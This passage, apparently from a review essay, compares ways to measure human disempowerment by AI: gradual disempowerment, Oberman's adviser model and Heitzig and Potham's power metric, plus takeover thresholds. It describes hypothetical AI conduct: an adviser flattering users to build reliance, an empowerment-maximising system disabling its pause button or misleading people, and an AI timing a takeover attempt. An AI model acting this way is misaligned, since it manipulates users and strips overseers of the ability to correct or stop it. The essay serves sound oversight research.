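The argument for a large loss also assumes that an AI system would gain more from force than from trade. Countries often trade to benefit from foreign labour instead of going to war, because war is expensive and they might lose. An AI system that used force would risk retaliation from people with their own AI systems, and hiring people would avoid much of that risk. Trade can also do harm, because a rich party can use economic pressure to control a poor one, but the argument for a large loss then needs more steps.

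Neither condition matters if an AI system simply takes resources. A system that aimed to acquire all the available land and energy could leave people with nothing, even if controlling them was not one of its goals.

People could also keep nearly everything they have and still be disenfranchised. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People could do everything they can do today but would have no say in most of what civilisation did. Some readers would deny that this is disempowerment. Whether it is depends partly on the baseline, because people would lose much more if they would otherwise have settled the galaxy themselves.

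Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and won't care whether people flourish. Under those assumptions, a severe loss would be fairly likely if the systems had broadly scoped goals and were much more capable than people. Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such extreme systems speculative.

### Losing influence that no single agent gains

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to educate people and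 keep them reasonably content.

If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, that reason would weaken. Suppose two competing companies let AI systems choose their suppliers, because whichever refused would lose business. Neither company gains an advantage over the other, but the managers of both have given up a decision. Each AI system handles only its own company's orders, so neither has much influence over the whole economy. If this happens in thousands of companies and ministries, people may lose control of the overall result without any agent gaining it.

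Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of what happens. Their cultural example is the Indigenous peoples of North America, who can use modern tools to produce and share more elaborate traditional art, yet have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. People's share of resources would fall in both cases, while a measure of what they can do for themselves would fall sharply only in the second.

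Some familiar statistics, such as wages, would give poor warning that people are losing power. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Someone who watched only wages would think workers were doing well until shortly before they lost most of their bargaining power.

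Fixing one kind of loss can also make another worse. A government could prevent poverty by taxing the profits from AI and giving everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the government for income, while it would no longer need revenue from them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil and face less pressure to answer to their people.

The comparison gives the argument some support, but it doesn't show that the loss is inevitable. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one long before it found oil. Voters who still have influence could use it to protect their position before governments stop needing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies and states that held back would fall behind those that didn't, so protection would probably require international agreement.

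Chin and colleagues regard both Bales's three kinds of disempowerment and this gradual version as similar to what they call loss of control. In each case, the power of any one AI system doesn't reliably indicate what people have lost, and this is a reason to measure people's power directly.

### What a person can guarantee

Oberman measures what one person can still secure when an AI adviser might be working against them. The adviser can only send messages, so it affects the world only when the person acts on its advice.

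The measure has two layers. The first ranks positions by inclusion. If one position offers every future that another does, it gives at least as much power, whatever the person wants. This leaves many pairs of positions unranked.

The second layer turns each set of futures into a number, which requires an extra assumption, such as what the person values. POWER and empowerment are also numbers of this kind. Such numbers can't reverse a ranking from the first layer, but they can produce different rankings of sets that the first layer leaves unranked.

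When an adviser is involved, the futures open to a person depend partly on what the adviser says. Oberman therefore defines the person's power as what they can guarantee whatever it says. For a given goal, this is

guaranteed value = max over the person's plans of (min over the adviser's messages of the value that results)

For each possible goal, the person picks the best plan they can, and the guaranteed value is what that plan achieves under the most harmful messages. The person's power is the full list of these values.

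Suppose someone can spend each day on a hard task they value at 1 or an easy one they value at 0. Without advice, they would always choose the hard task. Now they follow an adviser 30% of the time and their own plan otherwise. If the adviser always recommends the easy task, they average 0.7 a day, so they can guarantee themselves that much.

If the adviser is kind and always recommends the hard task, the person gets the full 1 a day. Their guarantee is still 0.7, because they couldn't resist if the kindness stopped. Oberman has a separate index of loss that gives the adviser credit for actual help, and the kind adviser scores zero on it. This index measures how the person is doing, while the guarantee measures how badly things could go.

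The adviser's power is the largest change it could make to the person's default course. Oberman measures this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the default and changed courses give to any event. In the example, the adviser can raise the probability of the easy task from 0 to 0.3, so its power is 0.3.

The person's loss is also 0.3 here, but it needn't equal the adviser's power. If the choice were between two equally good routes home, the adviser could still redirect the person 30% of the time and would still have a power of 0.3, but the person would lose nothing. This is an example of Bales's point that one party's gain doesn't determine another's loss.

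Oberman proves that following advice more often can never raise what a person can guarantee for themselves, whatever their goals. Over a long period, even a little influence can cause a large loss. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a person whose adviser redirects 5% of their behaviour at every step could lose up to half of the total value available. The loss can be this large because one bad step may affect everything that comes after it.

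### When it pays to build reliance

So far, the person's reliance on the adviser has been fixed, but Oberman then lets the adviser change it. Suppose the adviser is rewarded for the person's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that flatters the person or otherwise makes them more dependent.

In Oberman's numerical example, the flattering answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. It also moves the user 1% of the way from their current reliance to complete reliance, so a user who starts at zero moves to 1%. A more reliant user questions the same answers less and rates them higher, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. The table shows whether the later gains from flattery in the first round make up for the initial loss.

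| Rounds in the session | Later rounds that benefit | Approval gained later | Approval lost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.102 | 0.100 |

If reliance goes back to zero after each session, an adviser that maximises approval builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. The effect is tiny at first. In a sixteen-round session, flattery is worthwhile to the adviser only in the first round, so reliance never rises above 1%.

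Much longer relationships are more dangerous. Without resets, the same adviser would flatter the user for 64 rounds, until the user followed about 47% of its advice. If it valued each round only 1% less than the one before, it would keep flattering the user until they followed about 90%.

The figure of sixteen rounds depends on the numbers in the example and is not a general limit for safe conversations. If flattery initially reduced the adviser's reward by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the adviser would never gain from it overall, however long the relationship lasted, because the later gains could never total more than 0.19. More generally, the same adviser with the same reward may behave well in short sessions and badly in long ones, so a test of short conversations could miss the problem.

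Checking the user's reliance when the adviser is launched doesn't help much, because the adviser can increase it afterwards. Oberman considers two alternatives. A limit on reliance that the adviser can't change restricts how far the user's guarantee can fall from its current level. Regular resets remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance if they are frequent enough.

Neither reverses harm that has already happened. Suppose reliance is capped at 1% and stays there, and the adviser recommends the same irreversible mistake every day. The chance that the user has avoided the mistake after 300 days is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%.

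These results come from a mathematical model and haven't been measured in real users. The model represents reliance as one number, although people may trust an assistant about recipes and ignore it about money. It assumes the adviser can recommend anything the user might have done anyway, and the reliance calculation assumes reliance doesn't fade within a session. The incentive to flatter disappears if approval doesn't rise with reliance.

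The user in the model either obeys the advice or does what they had already planned. A real driver who is told to take a detour might infer traffic ahead and choose a third route. People who use advice in this way may be able to guarantee more than the model suggests.

Two other omissions could make the model's results too optimistic. The model keeps the user's goals fixed, so it leaves out any influence on what the user wants. It also keeps their unaided skill fixed, so its measure misses the loss when someone forgets how to do the hard task alone, which resetting an assistant's memory wouldn't reverse.

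### Counting the goals a person could attain

Oberman has to assume what a person values in order to express their power as one number. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead count how many different goals the person could attain. They designed the measure for an AI system to increase, but it can also be used to track what people have lost.

For each possible goal, they calculate a capability, C. This is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they had it, with a discount for delay. The person's individual power, in bits, is

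I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

where ζ is a number greater than 1 that gives extra weight to reliable goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2, which gives these results:

| Number of goals | Capability for each | Sum of squares | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |

Eight goals that the person attains half the time are worth the same as two they are sure to attain. If ζ were 1, the eight goals would be worth 2 bits, the same as four certain ones.

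Unlike empowerment, the measure accounts for human mistakes. For example, a person might have a menu on which every option fulfils a different goal, and be 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With 8 options, they choose correctly 74% of the time and have 2.1 bits of power. Their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options, they choose correctly 17% of the time and their power falls to 1.5 bits. Their empowerment, which assumes that they use the menu perfectly, would keep rising to 6.6 bits.

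The measure doesn't require knowing anyone's actual goals, but someone has to list the possible ones, and each counts equally. A heating panel with a million display colours would therefore greatly increase someone's power if each colour were a separate goal and they could reliably select it. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a poor choice of goals could make an AI system think it was helping when it wasn't.

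### Adding up power across people

An average of individual power would hide who has lost it. Two people with 3 bits each have the same average as one with 5 bits and one with 1. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to those with the least:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

Here ξ sets how strongly the measure penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, the totals for two people are as follows.

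| First person | Second person | Total, P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 |
| 4 bits | 2 bits | 1.68 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.91 |
| 20 bits | 1 bit | 1.00 |

As long as the second person has only 1 bit, the total can't rise above 1, however powerful the first becomes. This helps detect a kind of loss that Bales's definition of disenfranchisement excludes. Under a single human dictator, the total would be very low because nearly everyone else would have little power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a single value from 0 to 1 and doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people.

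The protection for the least powerful is limited, because for any fixed ξ, gains to enough other people can outweigh one person's complete loss. Suppose that three people have 1 bit each, and the first loses their only choice and drops to zero. With ξ = 1, no gain to just one of the others can make up for this. But if both of the others rise to 3 bits, the total increases from −0.58 to −0.32, so the change counts as an improvement. A larger ξ would require more people to benefit before the total rose.

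The total also falls when the population grows, even if each person still has the same number of bits. One person with 3 bits has a total of 3, two people with 3 bits each have a total of 2, and eight have a total of 0. The measure is therefore suitable for following a fixed group of people over time, but misleading for comparing a large country with a small one.

Heitzig and Potham also leave out how much each person can influence other people. Their individual measure is about power-to, so a hermit and a general could get the same score if both could attain equally many of their own goals equally reliably.

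### A test of the metrics and some side effects

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) contains an earlier version of the measure and tests it in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separates a person from the square they want to reach. A robot in the grid doesn't know which square that is. Its only aim is to increase the person's power, treating every open square as a possible goal.

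In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a system can learn a useful sequence of actions without guessing what someone wants. The case is very easy because opening the door gives the person more options and leaves nobody worse off. With only one person in the grid, the experiment couldn't test how the robot would share power between people. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves further testing to a companion paper.

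Heitzig and Potham openly discuss how a system that increased human power by their measure might behave badly:

- It would often prevent people from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. If people relied on it heavily, it might even disable its pause button.
- It might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped them to cooperate.
- It might become more powerful than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.
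- It might shift power from some people to others.

They say these effects aren't clearly undesirable, since they would occur only when total human power rises. That reply depends on the measure being right. The measure bases people's capabilities on how the AI system is expected to behave, so people lose almost no measured power by relying completely on a dependable benefactor. Oberman's guarantee would fall in that situation, because it counts what would happen if the benefactor turned against them. A system that disabled its own pause button could therefore raise people's power on one measure and lower it on the other.

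As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it had a small chance of starting to act at random or even of minimising human power. It would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it. The size of this reduction would depend on the probability its designers chose.

### Heavy use of AI and loss of power

These measures would all be very difficult to calculate for a whole society, so researchers have proposed indicators that are easier to collect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely consumed content people still create. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

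The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many such proposals don't distinguish between AI that empowers people and AI that disempowers them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily lose any important power, and many people would see it as a sign that AI was doing valuable work for them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the difference between helping people and displacing their influence as an open research question.

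This is a strong objection to treating adoption as a measure of loss. Adoption can still be a useful warning, because people can't become dependent on a system that nobody uses. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar distinction for individual users. A change in someone's behaviour doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, but losing the ability to tell whether a news report is reliable could.

Counting options has the opposite weakness, because it can make people look powerful when they aren't. The same post describes a hypothetical AI system that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person could in principle bring about almost anything, but can't get what they want. Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this case better than empowerment does, provided that its model of human behaviour includes the person's ignorance.

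The post proposes other signs of disempowerment. People may become less able to predict what a system will do, they may report feeling disempowered, or they may approve its decisions without checking them. Planted errors can reveal this lack of checking. A commenter warns that they would miss failures of the institution around the reviewer. For example, a reviewer might spot a serious error and say nothing for fear of legal liability, or report it and get a response too late.

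A more basic problem with self-reports is that people may have no complaint to report if an AI system has shaped what they want, as in the third face of power. Surveys are better at detecting losses that people have noticed.

These tests can reveal differences that adoption rates do not. In an invented example, two accountants each let an AI system draft 95% of their entries. The first catches 90% of the errors that a researcher plants, and could finish 60% of the usual work during an outage. The second catches 10% of the errors and could finish 5% of the work. Their adoption rates are identical, but the first has kept far more of the ability to correct the system or manage without it. An employer could collect both figures fairly easily, although a short outage would reveal little about skills that take years to fade.

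### Scoring the three agents

The Investor's gain is the least informative about what people have lost. If it earned its 8% of the world's financial assets by financing new factories, other people may be richer too. If it bought existing assets, the sellers received a price they accepted. People no longer receive the returns on those assets, and the Investor could use its wealth to outbid them for scarce goods. But it has no votes in companies, so people have given up little control over them.

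The Operator barely reduces people's power while it behaves as usual. Suppose that each of its 400 million customers can attain 64 goals while payments work (6 bits of individual power) and only 4 when they don't (2 bits). If they face a 1% chance that the Operator will halt payments before they can attain the other 60 goals, Heitzig and Potham's formula (with ζ = 2) gives each customer 5.97 bits. A worst-case measure like Oberman's gives each only 2. A halt would take 4 bits from each customer without giving them to anyone else.

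Oberman's model shows a danger from the Adviser that M doesn't. If the Adviser's recommendation raises a measure's chance of adoption from 70% to 90%, the model implies that officials follow its advice two thirds of the time, since 1/3 × 70% + 2/3 × 100% = 90%. If it advised against the same measure, they would adopt it only 1/3 × 70%, or about 23%, of the time. The Adviser's M for a favourable recommendation is 0.2, but it can move the adoption rate by 67 percentage points by choosing what to recommend. That figure assumes that officials would follow harmful advice as readily as helpful advice.

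| Agent | What people lose while it behaves as usual | What they could lose if it turned against them |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | The returns on 8% of financial assets | Some of their savings, if it sold everything at once |
| Operator | Almost nothing | Whatever depends on payments, until another system is running |
| Adviser | Officials' own choice on about 20 measures in every 100 it recommends | Officials' own choice on up to two thirds of measures |

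If nobody can hold the Operator to account, it dominates its customers in Bales's sense even if it never halts a payment. If it did halt payments, it would also partly incapacitate them. The Adviser comes closest to disenfranchising people, because it can change what 100 governments do. How serious that is depends on whether the officials, or the voters who can replace them, could still stop listening to it.

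## How much power, for how long, amounts to disempowerment

Few people would say that the Adviser had disempowered anyone if officials could stop listening to it tomorrow, but most probably would if officials could never stop. Writers on AI risk have proposed several thresholds for dangerous power. Some concern the harm an agent does or could do, and others concern how much control people lose and whether they can get it back.

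### A trillion dollars of damage

Carlsmith's argument contains one threshold of each kind. In its fourth step, AI systems seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. In the fifth, this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. In 2021, Carlsmith gave the fourth step a 65% chance if the first three hold, and the fifth a 40% chance if the fourth holds too. By these estimates, power-seeking that crosses the damage threshold has a 60% chance of stopping short of permanent disempowerment.

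Damage measures harm, the gap between what people have and what they would otherwise have had. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, far above the trillion-dollar threshold, but governments, courts and companies kept control of decisions.

Control can also change hands without any damage. *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which the US economy triples by 2035. In the scenario, AI systems loyal to two companies draft most government proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other decision-makers see. The companies' executives could seize power openly but don't need to. Anyone who watched only for damage would miss this transfer of control. Carlsmith likewise accepts that an AI system could gain power mainly by selling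 useful goods and services.

The first threshold may still be useful as a warning, since Carlsmith thinks the situation would look dire once damage reached that level. But the Alignment Newsletter summarises a reply to Carlsmith whose author expects no such warning. He or she thinks there is too narrow a range of capability in which systems could do trillions of dollars of damage but not cause an existential catastrophe, so the world wouldn't see such systems in practice.

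In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) try to measure both harm and duration. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but could estimate the economic cost of only 12. Their chart plots severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They use cost as a stand-in for both, on a logarithmic scale where $550 trillion scores 100. A cost of $1.4 billion, their threshold for a national-level event in the United States, scores 62. Carlsmith's trillion dollars would score about 81.

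Both axes of Stix and colleagues' chart use the same number, so every scenario lies on a diagonal line. A permanent loss of control that cost nobody any money would score zero on persistence. Persistence also covers only stopping the harm, which they compare to interrupting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. They acknowledge that cost may be an imperfect proxy, and they leave human disempowerment out of the chart because it is too uncertain. Their scale is therefore a finer version of Carlsmith's first threshold, but it can't replace the second.

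### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a technological or other lead large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition, in which the agent has an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. In RAND's coalition metrics, such an agent would be a decisive coalition of one on every question.

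Decisive strategic advantage is a measure of what an agent could do. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats gaining the advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps, and assumes that merely having it is not a catastrophe. Whether an agent has the advantage also depends on its opposition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page, a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

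*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a weaker threshold. An agent has a major strategic advantage if it could cause a catastrophe, defined as serious harm on a global scale with at least ten million deaths. One "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, might be enough, depending on the world's defences, even if the agent doesn't outperform people at everything. An agent with only human-level intelligence could start a world war if it controlled a nuclear power's arsenal.

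Sotala's threshold matters partly because a system might act long before it could dominate the world. Suppose it has a 20% chance of taking over if it acts today. Preparing for a year would raise that to 90% if no rival acted first, but a rival is 80% likely to do so and block it. Waiting therefore gives it only an 18% chance (0.2 × 90%), so it does better to act today. That attempt would fail four times in five, and even a failed attempt could kill millions.

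### Stead and Hobbs's three conditions

Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, combine several of these ideas. Their definition of extreme concentration has three conditions:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire a great deal of power.
- The actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The arrangement becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

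Measures of resources or reach can test only the first condition. Stead and Hobbs report, for example, that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Like the shares of computing power discussed earlier, these figures show who is well placed to gain from AI.

Reach is a poor measure of the second condition, disempowerment. The maker of a popular phone can affect billions of people without leaving any of them less able to run their lives or choose their government. Checking for disempowerment requires measuring what those people can still do. Entrenchment depends on what would happen if somebody challenged the actor, so TSMC's 90% share doesn't show whether a well-funded competitor would need five years or fifty to catch up.

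| Threshold | What it measures | Must the agent use its power? | Must the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion of damage | Harm done | Yes | No |
| Major strategic advantage | Harm the agent could do | No | No |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Control the agent could take | No | Not by definition |
| Permanent disempowerment | Control that people have lost | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Extreme concentration | Power gained, control lost and entrenchment | Yes | Yes |

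The thresholds also differ in who has to lose power. An actor that permanently disempowered five billion of the world's eight billion people would meet Stead and Hobbs's definition but not Carlsmith's. A human dictator of the whole world would also meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, although Bales wouldn't count this as disenfranchisement. 80,000 Hours sets a higher bar, requiring that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would fall short, because no single institution makes all those decisions today.

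### Power to destroy and power to direct

Nuclear weapons are the clearest test of whether the ability to destroy other states gives a state control over what they do. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state threatened force to make another change its behavior. It found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of the same researchers' later book, gives success rates of 20% for nuclear states and 32% for the rest. The rate for nuclear states was only 16% when the target had no nuclear weapons.

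These figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The nuclear states succeeded only ten times, which implies about 50 threats. Three of the ten successes were the same event, counted once each for the United States, France and Britain, when Serbia was made to withdraw its heavy guns from Sarajevo. Counting it only once would cut the success rate to about 17%.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear threats are hard to believe. A nuclear strike is a poor way to seize territory or make a government hand over terrorists, and it would have severe consequences for the attacker. Targets also usually care more about keeping what they have than attackers do about gaining it. This last point favours a nuclear state that is defending itself, and Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons can deter attacks but are less effective at changing the status quo.

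Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, object that states can often back out before a crisis begins, so the crises that do occur are between well-matched sides and nuclear strength doesn't predict who will win them. If weaker states give way early, the record also misses part of nuclear states' influence, much as M misses the influence of the factory owner whom the mayor never dares to tax. When a threat comes as a surprise, such as the American threat to Japan in 1945, the target has had no chance to back out, and they expect nuclear capability to affect the result. Their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that nuclear threats succeeded 30% of the time.

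This objection seems important for AI, because people may not know what a new system can do until it makes its first threat. But even a successful threat usually wins only one concession. A single act can destroy a city, but governing one requires people to collect taxes, teach children and repair roads as directed, year after year, and somebody to notice when they don't.

A narrow power to block decisions can matter more than broad control if the agent can use it to block its own removal. An agent that settles 30% of a country's decisions until voters remove it after four years has settled the equivalent of 1.2 years of the country's decisions. An agent that settles only 2%, but that nobody can remove, reaches the same total after 60 years, or after about 20 years if its share grows by a tenth each year.

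### Testing the Operator

The Operator fits the first claim well. Suppose that halting payments costs each of its 400 million customers $50 a day, or $20 billion a day in total. The damage would pass Stix and colleagues' threshold for a national-level event in less than two hours, and Carlsmith's threshold after 50 days. It would total $600 billion if banks needed 30 days to replace the system, and $1.8 trillion if they needed 90. In practice, the daily cost would change as people found substitutes or ran out of supplies. The Operator still couldn't set a tax rate or appoint a minister during the halt.

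The Operator could demand that a government change a law and threaten to halt payments otherwise. But if it carried out the threat, it would probably lose its position, because banks would rush to replace it. The threat is more believable if the government is already about to replace the Operator, which then has little left to lose, so the ability to halt payments is more useful for defending its position than for extending it.

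The second claim is only partly true of the Operator. A veto over its own replacement would let it keep running payments indefinitely, but it would still do nothing else. The veto would matter much more if governments kept adding functions to the system, such as collecting taxes and paying pensions.

### Whether people can take power back

Of the dimensions of scope, duration separates these cases most clearly. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. This may come years before anyone sees a takeover. By the same reasoning, handing work to AI isn't disempowerment as long as people can take it back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people might keep that ability through effective decision rights, options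 for replacement, or institutions that can revise the arrangement.

To take power back, people must first notice that they are losing it, which is difficult if their information comes from the system gaining it. They then need a way to contest the system's decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that a formal objections process can make matters worse, because an institution may use it to justify delegating even more. Counting the objections that change a decision is therefore more informative than checking whether such a process exists.

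Even a successful objection achieves little if the alternatives have disappeared. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Google redesigned its Chrome browser's extension system. Volunteers still maintained lists of content to filter out, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. Running them in full again would have required changing the browser itself, even though no political decision had banned the lists.

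People can also lose the skills they would need. In a mathematical model from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), human skill H runs from 0 to 1, D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning through practice and the second represents forgetting. The constants α and β set how fast each happens, and ε is a small positive number. The paper concludes that once skill nears zero, even removing the AI can't restore it, because people have nothing left to build on.

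As written, however, the equation allows a slow recovery. Suppose that people completely stop delegating and α is 1 per year. If they still have a tenth of full skill, they get back to half in about two years. If they have none, reaching half takes 4.6 years when ε is 0.01 and 9.2 years when it is 0.0001. Skill is lost forever only if ε is zero, which would mean that no textbooks, retired experts or other sources of knowledge remained.

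A loss of power can be permanent in practice even when recovery is possible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would rationally choose to do it. A ministry might be able to retrain its staff in nine years but never do so, because the AI system works well and elections come every four years. A measure of disempowerment should therefore include the cost of reversal as well as the time it would take.

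### What to record

Several observations would help show whether people could take power back. Researchers have already made some of them, but only for particular systems or companies.

| Observation | How to make it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What an AI system can do without its user | List possible outcomes and check who can bring about each | Measured for coding agents |
| Who can change the rules | Read company charters, contracts and software permissions | Documented for some companies, including Anthropic |
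| How often people overrule the system | Count the decisions they change | Proposed |
| Time to replace the agent | Run timed drills with a substitute | Proposed |
| Share of decisions with a working human alternative | Have people make a sample of decisions without the system | Proposed |
| Cost of the human alternative | Record staff time, delays and errors in those trials | Proposed |

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes tracking overrides, as Boudreaux does. In finance, it suggests checking whether a transaction becomes irreversible before anyone has properly reviewed it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, recommends a register of all delegated work and requires that people be able to take back any task without difficulty or stigma. Researchers could sample decisions from such a register.

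A human alternative has to work for all the decisions at once. A hospital may have doctors who can read any scan its AI system reads, but only enough of them to read a tenth of each day's scans. Testing one scan at a time would give a score of 100%, whereas switching off the system for a day would give 10%.

The cost of the human alternative is just as important. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proves that counting only failures can make a switch to people look better than it is. Suppose an AI system fails on 5% of 1,000 tasks and people fail on 2%. Switching to people prevents 30 failures. But if having a person do a task costs a twentieth as much as a failure, having people do all 1,000 tasks adds a cost equal to 50 failures, so the switch does more harm than good. An organisation in this position could use people instead of the AI system but has a strong reason not to.

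### The case that bounded power stays bounded

Most powerful agents never become all-powerful, because rivals, laws and their dependence on other people hold them back. Carlsmith thinks similar limits could hold back AI. Serious incidents might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in some countries. A power-seeking AI system would also have to compete with other AI systems, and might need chips, factories and human workers that it didn't control.

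*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an advanced AI system might overwhelm opponents who have today's AI but not those who are only slightly behind. Countries that feared losing might also sabotage or attack the leader. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that to gain a decisive military advantage, a state would have to undermine other countries' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. 80,000 Hours adds that people who want to seize power may hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them.

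Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken each of these restraints. A self-reinforcing lead could put an actor beyond its rivals' reach. Heads of state have needed generals and officials who could refuse illegal orders or stage a coup, but loyal AI systems could replace them. Automation could end rulers' need for workers and soldiers, as in gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith doubts that people could safely leave a misaligned AI system in control of one contained domain, since a system with long-term goals would have reason to keep expanding its control.

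The historical record is therefore good evidence about agents that depend on people, but much weaker evidence about agents that don't. Several observations could help show which view is right about AI.

| Restraint | Sign that it is holding | Sign that it is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Others soon match the leading systems | The leader's advantage keeps growing |
| Law | Courts order changes to AI systems and their operators comply | Governments grant exceptions because they can't do without a system |
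| Dependence on people | A strike can still stop the work | AI systems can maintain and expand themselves without human labour |

The last sign is self-sufficient AI, an idea Ajeya Cotra explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. If a plague killed everyone, self-sufficient AI systems could still run their power plants, mine quartz and make new chips. Reaching this point wouldn't show that the systems had taken control, but people could no longer rely on being needed.

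A fall in the number of incidents could mean that developers had fixed the problem, but Carlsmith warns that more capable systems may just be better at predicting when people would catch them. The time people take to correct each failure would be more informative. If it stayed short as AI systems became more capable and more widely used, the case that their power will stay bounded would be much stronger.

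### Scoring the three agents

| Agent | Could it do $1 trillion of damage? | Could it govern? | What could make its power last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Perhaps, by selling everything at once | No | A legal right to its assets that nobody can revoke |
| Operator | Yes, if replacing it takes more than 50 days | No | The ability to deter or block its replacement |
| Adviser | Yes, if officials follow bad enough advice | In part, through officials | Officials who can't or won't decide without it |

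The Adviser comes closest to the thresholds based on control, even though officials can legally ignore it. Sotala describes a similar case: a company's AI system officially only gives advice, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody will risk their job by rejecting it. An analyst could test whether officials are in that position by taking the Adviser away from a few ministries for a month and seeing which decisions they could still make.
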